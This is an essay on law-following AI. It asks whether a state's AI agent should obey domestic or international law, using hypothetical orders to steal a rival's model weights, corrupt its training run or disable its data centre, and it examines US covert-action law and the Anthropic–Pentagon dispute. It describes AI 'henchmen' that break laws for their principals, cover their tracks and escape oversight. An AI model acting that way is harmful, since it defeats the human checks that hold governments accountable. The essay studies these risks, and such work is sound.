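# Which Legal System Should a State's Law-Following AI Obey?

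## Law-following AI and the two bodies of law that bind a state

A law-following AI is an AI agent that carries out the instructions of a person or body, called its principal, but refuses illegal orders and will not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. Legal scholars have proposed it for a world in which AI agents do much of the work that officials, soldiers and company employees do now. "Illegal" has a fairly settled meaning when the principal is a private person at home, but it has at least two meanings when the principal is a state acting outside its borders. The state's domestic law may authorize an operation that international law, the rules that bind states toward one another, forbids or leaves in dispute. This ambiguity would matter more if two states were racing to build the most capable AI systems, because each would have reasons to steal from the other, sabotage it or cut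 corners to get ahead.

### Henchmen, values and law

*Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, gives the fullest statement of the proposal. The article concerns an AI agent that can do anything a human expert can do in front of a computer, and it takes its vocabulary from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An agent is loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit according to the principal's instructions. Designers still have to choose what a loyal agent does when its principal orders something illegal, or when breaking the law would be the quickest way to get the job done.

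An AI henchman breaks the law whenever this serves its principal. It can still be cautious, because it weighs the expected legal penalty against the benefit. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps scrupulously to the speed limit because a traffic stop would be far worse than arriving a few minutes later. They also compare it to the "bad man" of Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., the American judge who suggested in 1897 that anyone wanting to know the law should look at it as a man who cares only about its material consequences. They model the law-following AI on what the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called the internal point of view, the attitude of someone who treats a legal rule as a guide to conduct whether or not a sanction is likely. The proposal requires only that a machine behave as if it held this attitude, whether or not it could actually hold it.

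A value-aligned AI follows its principal's wishes within ethical limits, which the developer usually chooses, so it may refuse lawful requests. Google faced criticism over such limits in early 2024, when its Gemini image generator depicted German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to draw a white couple. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) objects, on agency-law grounds, that a developer who imposes its own definition of harmlessness interferes with the loyalty the agent owes its user. It argues that the agent should instead be loyal to the user except where an action would break the law.

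O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons for preferring law to values as the outer limit. In a republic, elected representatives enact the law. People broadly agree on where to find it (constitutions, statutes, regulations, case law), and its rules tend to be clearer than moral maxims. Unlike ethics, law also has established procedures for settling disagreements about what a rule means. They do not think the law is a complete guide to right conduct, and they do not ask for obedience to every law. They care most about basic tort law and the core of criminal and constitutional law, and they leave open how much legal risk an agent may take.

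### Why the case is strongest for governments

Much of the law works by threatening consequences after the fact, such as lawsuits and prosecutions. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, accept that these threats may restrain private users of AI henchmen reasonably well, and they take no firm position on whether private henchmen should be banned. The same threats restrain government less well, because the state and its officials have legal protections that ordinary defendants lack.

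The literature draws its examples from the United States. Immunity doctrines block many suits against officials. A statute makes the United States the defendant in place of federal employees for most wrongs they commit on the job. State and local governments routinely pay the damages when their officers lose. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held a president absolutely immune from prosecution for acts within his exclusive constitutional powers, though lawyers disagree about how far that immunity reaches. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that criminal abuses might be pardoned. The more than forty scholars at that workshop disagreed about how well liability would restrain private companies, but few contested that it would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials.

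A hypothetical from the 2025 article shows how the remaining protection can disappear. A prison warden, angry at an inmate, forges a doctor's note so that the pharmacy withholds the inmate's medicine, which permanently damages the inmate's eyesight. The inmate cannot sue the state because it has sovereign immunity. He can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and he will probably be compensated because the state will probably cover the warden's damages. If an AI agent held the warden's job and did the same thing, the inmate would have no one to sue in the warden's place, because the statute applies only to a "person", and the state would have no damages to cover. The medical staff would not be liable either, because they acted on a forged note, so the inmate would get nothing for the same injury.

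Human subordinates also have to consider their own risk of punishment. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor whom both pieces quote, calls the threat of criminal sanction for subordinates "a very powerful check on executive branch officials." The threat of prison does not deter an AI agent. A would-be dictator today needs soldiers, police and clerks to cooperate, and some of them may refuse, whereas a workforce of AI henchmen would not refuse.

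Secrecy makes these problems worse. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) point out in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that the My Lai massacre, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden exposed came to light because insiders disclosed them. Engineers will build government AI to guard secrets, so by default it will not leak, and officials who know this may give it their most controversial work. An AI agent acting online may also leave no sign of which government or office deployed it. Their concerns are partly about the future, since in May 2026 they judged that AI had not yet transformed the executive branch and expected government to keep lagging behind private firms.

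O'Keefe and colleagues take seriously the suggestion that governments should not use such agents, but doubt that this restraint would last. Citizens would lose the benefits of faster administration, and officials may need trusted AI systems to oversee untrusted ones. Foreign competitors might also use the agents, and the government would then feel it had little choice but to do the same. They propose instead that an agency should have to show that an agent follows the law before giving it power.

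O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan are most concerned about coercive power at home, such as surveillance, prosecution and prisons. But their reasons seem to apply at least as well to an intelligence service working abroad. Such a service deliberately hides its role, and the people it harms are mostly foreigners with little hope of a hearing in the state's courts. Abroad, however, it is no longer obvious what "follow the law" requires of the agent.

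In the 2025 article's military example, a president secretly orders a team of AI agents, "Cyber SEAL Team Six", to assassinate her election rival. That would be murder under American law and an attack on a civilian under the laws of war, so an agent would refuse whichever law it followed. But for many of the orders an intelligence service might give, whether the agent refused would depend on which law it followed.

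### Domestic law and international law

A state's domestic law consists of its constitution, statutes, regulations and court decisions. It binds people and organizations on the state's territory and the state's own officials, often even when they act abroad. Police, prosecutors and courts enforce it, though with the gaps just described when the government itself is the offender.

International law has no legislature. States make it, chiefly through treaties and custom. The usual starting point is Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, reprinted in a Loyola University New Orleans research guide. It directs the judges to apply treaties, which are written agreements that bind the states that join them, and international custom, "as evidence of a general practice accepted as law". The article then lists general principles of law, with court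 decisions and scholarly writing as aids to working out the rules.

States don't sign custom, so it has to be identified by a test, which the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019) sets out. There must be a general practice among states, meaning one that is widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old. States must also follow the practice out of a sense of legal right or obligation, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Rolling out a red carpet for a visiting president is common, but it is only a habit because no government thinks the law requires it. Public statements, diplomatic letters, government legal opinions and national court decisions can all be evidence of what states accept as law. Silence can also count if a state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A state can keep itself outside a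 new rule if it objects clearly while the rule is still forming, lets other states know and keeps objecting.

International law mainly binds states, although it also holds individuals to account for some crimes, such as war crimes. A state acts through people. The UN's International Law Commission drafted the Articles on State Responsibility to set out when a state answers for a wrong, and its commentary on them states that every act of a state involves an act or omission by a person or group. The drafters were not thinking of AI agents, but when an intelligence service orders an agent to act, human officials are involved, and the state would struggle to disown what the agent then did. A state can also be responsible for failing to act. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, that there were mines in its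 waters and did not warn other states.

No world police force enforces international law. A state that breaks an obligation owes restitution or compensation, and the injured state may respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance. The Court can hear a dispute between states only if they have consented to its jurisdiction. If weak punishment is the reason to build legal limits into an AI agent, that reason is stronger for international law than for domestic law. But the case for having AI follow law rather than values relied on elected legislatures, agreed sources and courts that can settle a dispute, and a rule of customary international law may have none of these.

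An act that one body of law permits may still violate the other. ICRC's *International Law Commission Report*, a page in the Red Cross's online casebook, reprints Article 3 of the Articles, under which international law decides whether a state's act is internationally wrongful, regardless of whether the state's own law calls it lawful. According to the drafters' commentary, which IHRDA, an African human rights institute, reproduces, they considered narrower wording that would only have stopped states from pleading their own law as an excuse. They chose the broader wording because the rule concerns where responsibility comes from, not just what a state may argue once another state accuses it.

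A recent case shows how domestic and international law can diverge. On January 3, 2026, American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and took him to the United States to face criminal charges. Eleven days earlier, the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that answers difficult legal questions for the executive branch, had finished a 22-page opinion on whether the president could order the military to help. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026) reports that the office concluded he could, on five grounds, including the severity of the allegations in the indictment. The lawyers did not examine Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids states to use force against one another. Church of the Brethren's *Legal issues raised by Jan 3 Venezuela action* quotes their explanation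 that international law "does not restrict the President as a matter of domestic law."

Outside lawyers also treated domestic and international law separately, and were much more critical of the operation under international law. An analysis in Lawfare, a national security law publication, found that the operation arguably fell within the very broad authority that the executive branch claims under domestic law, but called the likely justification under international law "deeply flawed". Another critic argued on the Transnational Litigation Blog that calling the raid law enforcement did not make it any more legal, because how far a country's laws reach is a separate question from where its police may act. An AI agent that relied on the Office of Legal Counsel's view of the law would have obeyed the order. If it had instead checked the order against the Charter, it would have had to consider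 the article that the government's lawyers had set aside, and it might well have refused.

### Four test orders

Four imagined orders make it possible to compare answers on the same facts. A state is racing a rival state to build the most capable AI systems. Its intelligence service has an AI agent at its disposal, which makes this the sponsoring state, the one that deploys and directs the agent and is its principal. The two states are not at war. At different points in the race the service gives the agent these instructions:

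1. Copy the model weights of the rival's leading developer. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. The developer keeps its original and may never notice.
2. Secretly corrupt the developer's next training run, the long computation that produces a new model. The machines go on working, but the model comes out worse than it should, and the developer loses months without knowing why.
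3. Physically disable the data centre where the developer trains its models, so that the equipment stops working and needs repair or replacement.
4. At home, skip the safety tests that the sponsoring state's own law requires before a new model goes into use, so that the model is ready sooner.

Copying leaves everything in the rival's hands intact, corruption spoils a product, and disabling the data centre causes physical damage and could endanger people. Skipping the tests involves no action on the rival's territory, though an unsafe model might also cause harm abroad. All four would help the sponsoring state in the race, and an AI henchman would weigh the chance of getting caught and then probably carry them out. A law-following agent must first check each order against its governing law, the body of law that determines whether it obeys. This requires settling which body of law that is.

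## What proposals, company rules and military contracts say about which law applies

The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe first described law-following AI in a series of online posts in 2022. He defined it as an AI system designed to comply rigorously with "some defined set of human-originating rules". He did not restrict who defines the set or where the rules come from. He thought it mattered little whether a legislature had enacted them, since people can make most private rules binding on themselves by contract. He cared that the system treats the rules as binding and reads them the way lawyers read law. When early readers objected that many laws are outdated or badly drafted, he answered that an AI need not follow all of them and that the right set could vary from system to system. On this definition, an agent could obey only its own state's statutes, or only the UN Charter, and still be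 a law-following AI.

O'Keefe also suggested that an agent unsure whether an action was legal could consult an adviser, human or automated, who would estimate how a fair legal dispute about the action would come out if everyone knew all the facts. This works well for his own example, a robot mover that avoids knocking over a vase, because any local court would apply the same property law. It works less well for an order to corrupt a foreign developer's training run, because the adviser must pick a tribunal before predicting the outcome, and that choice largely decides which law applies. A court in the sponsoring state would start from that state's statutes, a court in the rival state from the rival's criminal code, and the International Court of Justice from treaties and custom.

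### What the 2025 article leaves to later research

O'Keefe and colleagues built their 2025 article on these posts and narrowed the set of rules somewhat, toward constitutional law, criminal law and basic tort law, but they left the choice open. Question 2 of the ten research questions that end the article is which laws a law-following AI should have to follow, and they discuss it in one short paragraph. They write that it matters much more for agents to refrain from murder and, when acting for the government, to follow the Constitution than to refrain from jaywalking. They add that obeying every law may be too burdensome and that lawmakers will probably need to write new laws for AI agents. Their discussion ranks the rules of a single legal system by importance. Questions 4 and 8 concern the separate problem of who interprets the law.

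The main text mentions international law only once, as the last item in a list of noncriminal wrongs that people can commit through a computer. A footnote adds that law-following agents could make treaties cheaper to enforce, which comes close to the idea of treaty-following AI, an agent that refuses to breach a designated treaty. The other sources of law that the authors name are domestic. They are writing about American government and want to protect "the American tradition of ordered liberty" from officials with AI that obeys them, so they had no particular need to ask what an agent owes to foreigners.

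The closest the article comes to a military operation is its "Cyber SEAL Team Six" story, in which the president's agents kill her rival by hacking a self-driving campaign bus and steering it off the Mackinac Bridge in Michigan. For simplicity, the article assumes in a footnote that every relevant act falls within United States jurisdiction. It takes the murder charge from the American military's criminal code. For the laws of war, it cites the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which is one government's version of the international rules. Those rules probably don't apply to the story, since they ordinarily govern only armed conflict, but the domestic murder charge could support the case by itself.

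To hide their tracks, the agents imitate the coding style of well-known foreign hacking groups. A foreign government wrongly blamed for killing an American presidential candidate would have a serious grievance, but the legal analysis covers only the killing.

### Duties borrowed from human beings

The 2022 definition assumed that laws would apply to the AI as they would to a human. In 2025 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that the law give AI agents duties about as broad as those of humans. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, including O'Keefe, surveyed the wider field of building law into AI systems. They describe much the same approach, in which the system follows the rules that would bind it if it were a human actor, whether or not those rules apply to machines.

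Lawmakers have used the same comparison. Recent AI safety laws in California and New York, quoted in the survey, refer to model conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in the 2025 article, described a lawless model as one that acts with too little regard for the legal duties a person in its position would have.

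This test is sensible for an agent that sells insurance or books flights, but it gives an odd result for an agent in an intelligence service. Suppose a human officer copied the rival developer's weights. Her own state's law may have authorized her to do it, though the criminal law of the rival developer's country very probably forbids it. But international law mainly binds states and places few obligations on her personally. If copying the weights breached an international obligation, the breach would be her state's. An agent that asked only what a human in its position could lawfully do might therefore overlook most of international law, even if it interpreted the law correctly.

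The 2025 article also contains the start of an argument for the opposite conclusion. O'Keefe and colleagues draw on agency law, under which a principal can generally authorise an agent to do only what the principal may lawfully do. An agent also has no duty to follow instructions that the principal has no legal right to give. The UN Charter is one of the limits on what a state may do. So if the Charter forbids the state to disable the rival's data centre, the state cannot authorise its agent to do it, and the agent should refuse even though no international rule binds the agent itself.

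This argument does not appear in the paper, but it is probably the best one the paper's framework offers for bringing in international law. Its weakness is that agency law is itself domestic law. An American court that had to find the "legal limits" on the American government would normally look for them in American law, as the Justice Department's lawyers did before the raid on Venezuela. The argument works only for someone who already accepts that the agent should treat international law as a source of those limits.

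Another passage in the paper suggests a middle course. It says law-following AI would let policymakers choose which laws should constrain a government's agents, building on "the existing legal duties of government agents". An AI agent would then be bound by the same duties as the official it replaced. Soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have some right to refuse them, although the paper describes the extent of that right as unclear. On this approach, international law would constrain the AI agent to the extent that it already constrains the official, which varies by country and office.

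### Choosing a jurisdiction

Kolt and colleagues go further than the 2025 article by asking directly which country's law an AI system should follow. They set out five design decisions for aligning a system with legal rules: which jurisdiction's law to use, which areas of law to include, how to interpret the law, how strong an assurance of compliance to demand, and how to enforce compliance. For the choice of jurisdiction, they refer designers to the established principles of conflict of laws. The options they list are where the system operates, where its servers are, and where its developer, deployer or user is. Elsewhere they add the location of the people its actions affect.

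They leave open who should make this choice, and name legislators, courts, developers and users as candidates. They also suggest that an agent could identify the jurisdiction from location data, information about its user, or a contract that specifies it. It would then look up the rules in a regularly updated database for that country, or find them in its deployer's standing instructions.

The survey treats the choice of international law as a separate decision from the choice of country or region. It lists international law beside criminal and constitutional law, as an area of public law that a designer might select. A designer who worked through the list in order would choose a country or region first and then the subjects. International law is not the law of any one country, but a designer who chose the sponsoring state first might end up with that state's own version of it, as its courts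 and government lawyers understand it. Kolt and colleagues offer a list of options and not a theory of legal systems, so it would be unfair to read too much into the layout. Still, the list gives a designer no way to record that the state's law and international law disagree about the same act.

Conflict of laws, also called private international law, is the set of rules courts use to decide which law governs a dispute involving several countries. Suppose a French shopper's AI agent buys a faulty bicycle from a German seller. A Dutch shopping site deploys the agent, which uses an American company's model and runs on servers in Ireland. A court would look at facts that connect the dispute to a country, such as where the parties live, where the seller had to deliver and which law the contract names. The table below applies the survey's options to the bicycle purchase and to the second test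 order, the secret corruption of a training run. In the second case, a company in the sponsoring state built the agent, and the intelligence service runs it on servers it rents in a third country.

| Connecting fact | Faulty bicycle | Corrupted training run |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent operates | France or Germany | Rival state |
| Where its servers are | Ireland | Third country |
| Where its developer is | United States | Sponsoring state |
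| Where its deployer is | Netherlands | Sponsoring state |
| Where its user is | France | Sponsoring state |
| Where the people affected are | France and Germany | Rival state |

The bicycle case involves more countries than the training run, but the choice of law matters less. French and German law will both give the buyer some remedy, and neither government minds much if a court applies the other's sales law. In the training run case, the rival's law would almost certainly make the operation a crime, while the sponsoring state's law may expressly authorize it. Every entry in the right-hand column is a country, so choosing among them could not lead the agent to international law.

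The principles of conflict of laws do little to settle which state's law the agent should obey, because courts developed them for private claims. Courts that readily apply foreign sales law have traditionally refused to enforce foreign criminal law, so these principles would not require an agent in the sponsoring state to obey the rival's hacking statute. They also assume that a court can hear the case, but states are generally immune in one another's courts for their official acts, and the International Court of Justice needs their consent.

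Tying an agent to the law of its deployer's home is reasonable when the deployer is a Dutch shopping site, which cannot change Dutch consumer law. But a state can rewrite its own law, so a state whose agent follows the deployer's law controls the limits on that agent.

A conflict-of-laws rule picks one law to decide a dispute, and the parties can then usually ignore the others. A state cannot set aside its international obligations this way. Choosing the sponsoring state's law for the agent would settle which law the agent checks, but the state would still owe its obligations to the rival.

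In practice, whoever tests an agent may choose which law applies without saying so. O'Keefe and colleagues want government AI agents to pass an evaluation, and its questions will have to come from some legal system. The existing benchmarks that Kolt and colleagues give as examples cover fairly narrow areas of regulation, such as the European Union's data protection law and its AI Act. An agent could get perfect scores on both without being tested on the use of force. The 2025 article suggests requiring private developers to disclose which laws, if any, they instruct their agents to follow, a modest remedy that would also suit governments.

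### The law of war

Scholars of machines and international law have studied autonomous weapons the longest, and one session of the 2025 workshop on law-following AI was about what could be learned from that work. In the workshop's proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many states have already endorsed something like law-following AI for the battlefield. They cite a political declaration that says military AI used in armed conflict must comply with states' obligations under international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought. So states can name international law as the standard for their AI when they want to.

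This law is hard to turn into instructions. An attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, but one view quoted in the proceedings is that this advantage cannot be calculated in the abstract. States often consider it largely impossible to define when a civilian becomes a direct participant in the fighting, and so a lawful target. A weapon can also err by applying the rules too loosely, which kills civilians, or too cautiously, in which case it may fail to engage a lawful target and put allied soldiers in danger.

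The proceedings also describe a mismatch between the law-following AI proposal, which regulates how people design a machine, and the law of war, which mostly regulates how people use one. The International Court of Justice, for example, held that the legality of nuclear weapons depended mainly on the circumstances of their use. But the law bans some weapons however they are used, such as biological weapons, whose effects cannot be limited to soldiers, and poisoned weapons, which cause needless suffering. States must also review a new weapon's legality before they deploy it.

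O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that a design requirement is most appropriate where limits on use cannot ensure compliance. They think AI agents may well meet this condition, because the models are opaque, can behave unexpectedly, may repeat errors systematically and often act with little supervision.

The proceedings discuss international law in more depth than anything else in the law-following literature, but they cover only part of the problem here. The law of war applies in armed conflict, and the sponsoring state and its rival are at peace when the agent is ordered to copy the weights and corrupt the training run. The proceedings also do not discuss what an agent should do if its own government's law authorizes an attack that the law of war forbids.

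Some participants suggested that an AI agent could owe duties to a whole network of people and institutions and have to balance them, instead of having the single principal assumed in law-following AI. This might leave more room for duties to foreigners. The broad beneficiaries mentioned in the proceedings are "the general public" and "the Constitution". A designer would need to decide whether, for example, the general public includes the employees of a data centre in a rival state.

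### What AI companies tell their models

AI companies already publish documents describing how their models should behave, and some mention law. Anthropic's 2023 constitution, a list of principles used to train its Claude models, included one to prefer responses least associated with "any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity", without reference to any particular country. According to Kolt and colleagues, this version also drew on Apple's terms of service and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. The declaration is not a treaty, but it gave the model a standard that no single government had written. Anthropic's revised constitution of 2026 no longer draws on the declaration. The revision tries to give more guidance on what Claude should do when its principles conflict, but a conflict within one company's document is a much smaller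 matter than a conflict between two legal systems.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, required them to "comply with applicable laws" and barred them from taking illegal actions themselves. OpenAI reorganized the document in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation and firm boundaries that the company sets.

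The word "applicable" makes the 2025 rule ambiguous. Strictly speaking, hardly any law applies to a model because, as Kolt and colleagues explain, AI systems do not yet count as legal actors with duties of their own. The applicable laws must then be those that bind somebody else, such as the company or its customer. If a customer asks for help with tax fraud in Ohio, it is clear enough which laws those are. But an intelligence service is bound by its own country's statutes and, at least in the view of other states, by that country's treaties too. An agent with only this rule to go on could defend either including the treaties or leaving them out.

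A company also has a commercial reason to read the rule narrowly. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that developers already train their models to avoid actions that could expose the company or its customers to legal liability. National courts are the most likely to impose such liability. No foreign government can sue an AI company in the International Court of Justice, which hears only disputes between states. A developer concerned about liability would therefore consider domestic law first, and might not consider international law at all. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure, however, how well the companies' models follow the law, or whether the models actively reason about their legal obligations.

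### The Pentagon and "any lawful use"

In 2026 the meaning of "lawful" became part of a public fight between Anthropic and the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the customer from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

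In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until February 27 to accept a term covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant risk to the department's supply chain, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

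Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use the models for every lawful purpose, and it argued that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. Anthropic replied in court that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's powers.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for its finding of risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*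 (2026) called the decision a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon. The restrictions cover the military's use of Claude and its contractors' use of it on Pentagon work. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was weighing its options.

The majority had to decide whether the purchasing law allowed the department to exclude Claude, which did not require it to say what makes a use lawful. The phrase "any lawful use" does not name a legal system. The department could mean American law alone, which is the approach the Justice Department took to Venezuela. The phrase can arguably be read more broadly, at least in wartime, because the department publishes a manual on the law of war and soldiers must disobey some orders that violate that law. For a covert operation in peacetime, where no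 such manual applies, the narrow reading seems more likely.

Anthropic's two prohibitions do not fill this gap. The rule on surveillance protects Americans, though Press Rundown describes it as a rule about domestic surveillance, which would cover a German living in Chicago and might leave out an American living in Berlin. Neither version would protect a German in Berlin. The rule on autonomous warfare does more for foreigners, because it applies regardless of the target's nationality and most targets of American weapons live abroad. But it concerns a method of killing. Neither prohibition would stop an agent from copying a rival developer's weights or corrupting its training run. The rule on warfare might cover disabling the data centre if the agent did it in a way that killed people, though that would stretch the rule's wording.

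The department's demand that law, not a company's values, should set the limits resembles the objection that supporters of law-following AI make to value-aligned AI. But a law-following agent would refuse an official's illegal order, while an "any lawful use" clause is a promise between a customer and a supplier and does not require the model to check anything. A government could therefore sign such a clause and still run an AI henchman. If an official broke the promise, the company would have to find out and then complain, which could be difficult when the work is secret.

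The dispute may also affect what developers are willing to build. Suppose a company trained a model to refuse any operation that breached the UN Charter, even one that American law authorized. The department would see this as another limit on lawful use, and one harder to negotiate over than a contract term because it would be part of the model's training. The September ruling does not establish that the department could exclude a supplier for that reason alone, since the majority relied on a specific finding about risk. But a company that had seen Anthropic lose its place in the Pentagon's supply chain would have good reason to let its military customer decide which law the model follows.

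## How domestic law authorizes covert and offensive operations abroad

An intelligence service that is allowed to choose which law its AI agent follows will probably choose its own state's. That law would contain few rules about what the service may do to foreigners and many about who must approve it. The United States publishes its approval rules in more detail than most countries, so American law is the best place to see how a law-following agent would apply such rules.

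### The presidential finding

The main American statute is *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. § 3093), which lawyers call the covert action statute. It covers operations that aim "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" while hiding the government's role. Before such an operation starts, the president must determine in a written document, called a finding, that it is necessary for an identifiable foreign policy goal and important to national security. In an emergency, the president must record the decision when making it but has up to 48 hours to turn it into a written finding.

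A presidential finding cannot authorize a covert operation that has already happened. Congress added this rule to the statute in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which Ronald Reagan signed a finding to retroactively approve the CIA's part in an arms shipment to Iran. A finding must also name every agency with a significant role and state whether third parties will take part. No agency may spend money on an operation until a finding exists for it.

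The president must report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees, normally before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances he can limit the report to a small group of congressional leaders, the "Gang of Eight", if he gives them written reasons. After 180 days he must either show the finding to the full committees or give the leaders reasons for continuing to withhold it. He can also wait until afterwards to tell Congress, but he must then do so "in a timely fashion" and explain why he gave no prior notice. The committees can object, but the operation does not need their approval, as PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes federal law, notes.

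The statute puts few limits on the operation itself. A covert action may not aim to influence American politics, public opinion or media, and a finding cannot authorize a breach of the Constitution or an American statute. The covert action statute has no similar rule for treaties or customary international law.

### What officials have said about international law

Nominees for CIA general counsel have had to explain the consequences of this omission to the Senate. Caroline Krass, whom President Obama nominated and who later held the post, gave the clearest answer in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Ms. Caroline D. Krass* (2013). She reasoned from the wording that Congress had not stopped the president from authorizing a covert action that violates customary international law or a treaty that is not self-executing, meaning one that American courts will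 not apply until a statute gives it effect. She added that the government generally respects international law in covert action and obeys it "to the extent possible".

Senators asked how the government decides when compliance is possible. She replied, in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Questions for the Record* (2013), that the CIA's general counsel and senior lawyers from other departments check a proposed operation against American and international law. If the Justice Department believed the operation would violate American law, she would tell the CIA's director to end it. If it violated only a treaty or custom, she would make sure the director knew, so that officials could discuss whether to recommend that the president "nonetheless authorize" it. She would also want them to consider what would happen if the operation came to light.

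Twelve years later Joshua Simmons, a nominee of President Trump, gave a shorter answer to the same question. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Joshua Simmons* (2025), he wrote that covert action must comply with the Constitution and statutes, which can include treaty obligations implemented by statute. He then repeated the phrase "to the extent possible". When the committee asked about his duty to ensure that the CIA acts in accordance with the Constitution, treaty obligations, statutes and executive orders, he replied that its activities must follow the Constitution and "applicable law".

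It is hard to tell how much restraint "to the extent possible" describes. It could mean that the government breaks international law only when it has no other way to protect a vital interest, or that it complies whenever compliance requires no sacrifice. The public record does not show how often presidents have gone ahead with an operation after a warning from their lawyers.

Krass's account could easily be turned into a design for an AI agent. The agent would refuse an order that violated an American statute. If an order violated only the UN Charter, the agent would write a memo saying so, then carry out the order if the president read the memo and signed anyway. This would be a law-following AI under O'Keefe's 2022 definition, which allows any defined set of binding rules, but on international law it would act more like a careful adviser.

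### Military cyber operations

The armed forces can often act without a presidential finding. The covert action statute exempts "traditional" military activities without defining them, which caused trouble once operations involved hacking. Chesney (2013), in *Computer Network Operations and U.S. Domestic Law*, traced the exemption to a compromise between Congress and the first Bush administration that appears only in the legislative history. Under that compromise, military personnel had to command and execute the operation, and fighting had to be under way or anticipated, meaning that the president or the defence secretary had authorized planning for it. Chesney doubted that everyone in government knew of this test or accepted it.

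Chesney thought that Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, could have passed the test if the military had run it. According to the journalist David Sanger, whom Chesney quotes, Defense Secretary Robert Gates insisted on moving the operation from military command to the intelligence agencies. President Obama then had to review and renew findings for it.

Congress settled much of this uncertainty in the defence authorization act for 2019, which became law in August 2018. The act expanded section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, so that a clandestine military operation in cyberspace counts as a traditional military activity and therefore needs no finding. The section also affirms that the armed forces may operate in cyberspace "short of hostilities" and in places where there is no fighting.

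Section 394 requires the president or the defence secretary to authorize any clandestine operation, and does not itself approve particular operations. A clandestine operation must also fit one of several categories. It can be part of a military plan that either official has approved in anticipation of hostilities, deter or defend against attacks and malicious cyber activity aimed at the United States, or support what the section calls "information related capabilities".

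Section 1642 of the same act applies if the president or the defence secretary determines that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks against the American government or people. They may then have Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" to disrupt, defeat and deter those attacks. Neither section mentions international law, though international lawyers also use the word "proportional".

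Congress hears about "sensitive" military cyber operations later than about most covert actions. The defence secretary must notify the defence committees within 48 hours after such an operation. According to PolicyRisk, the factors that can make an operation sensitive include the risks of collateral effects, political retaliation and unintended detection. Ali (2019) argues in *The Bloody Nose* that the notification rule does not change the oversight of some operations that prepare for a conventional attack.

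The president can therefore affect which procedure applies by choosing who gives the order. Krass wrote that when both the CIA and the military have the necessary authority, the president selects whichever suits the mission better. An AI agent working for the CIA would need a finding before sabotaging a foreign network, while an identical agent working for Cyber Command might need only the defence secretary's approval.

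An AI agent might not fit the older military test very well. A 1991 conference report that Krass quoted excluded activities outside "the direction and control of a military commander", and one could doubt whether a commander directs an agent that picks its own methods. The agent is not "military personnel" either. Section 394 probably removes most of the practical difficulty because it covers military operations in cyberspace without specifying who or what must carry them out.

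### Authorized, not prohibited, or immune

An operation can be "lawful" because a legal rule gives officials the power to carry it out, because no rule forbids it, or because nobody would face liability for it. Human officials usually want assurance on all three before they act, so lawyers often don't need to distinguish them. An AI agent's designer may have to choose which of these meanings to use.

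Krass and Combe disagree about whether the covert action statute authorizes covert actions that violate unimplemented treaties and customary international law. Krass claimed only that Congress had not prohibited such actions, and she located the president's power to order them in the Constitution. Combe goes further in *The Covert Action Statute* and argues that the statute itself provides domestic legal authority for them. An agent that wanted affirmative permission could find it in the statute if Combe is right, but if Krass is right it would have to look to the president's constitutional powers, which the Constitution sets out in a short text whose reach lawyers dispute.

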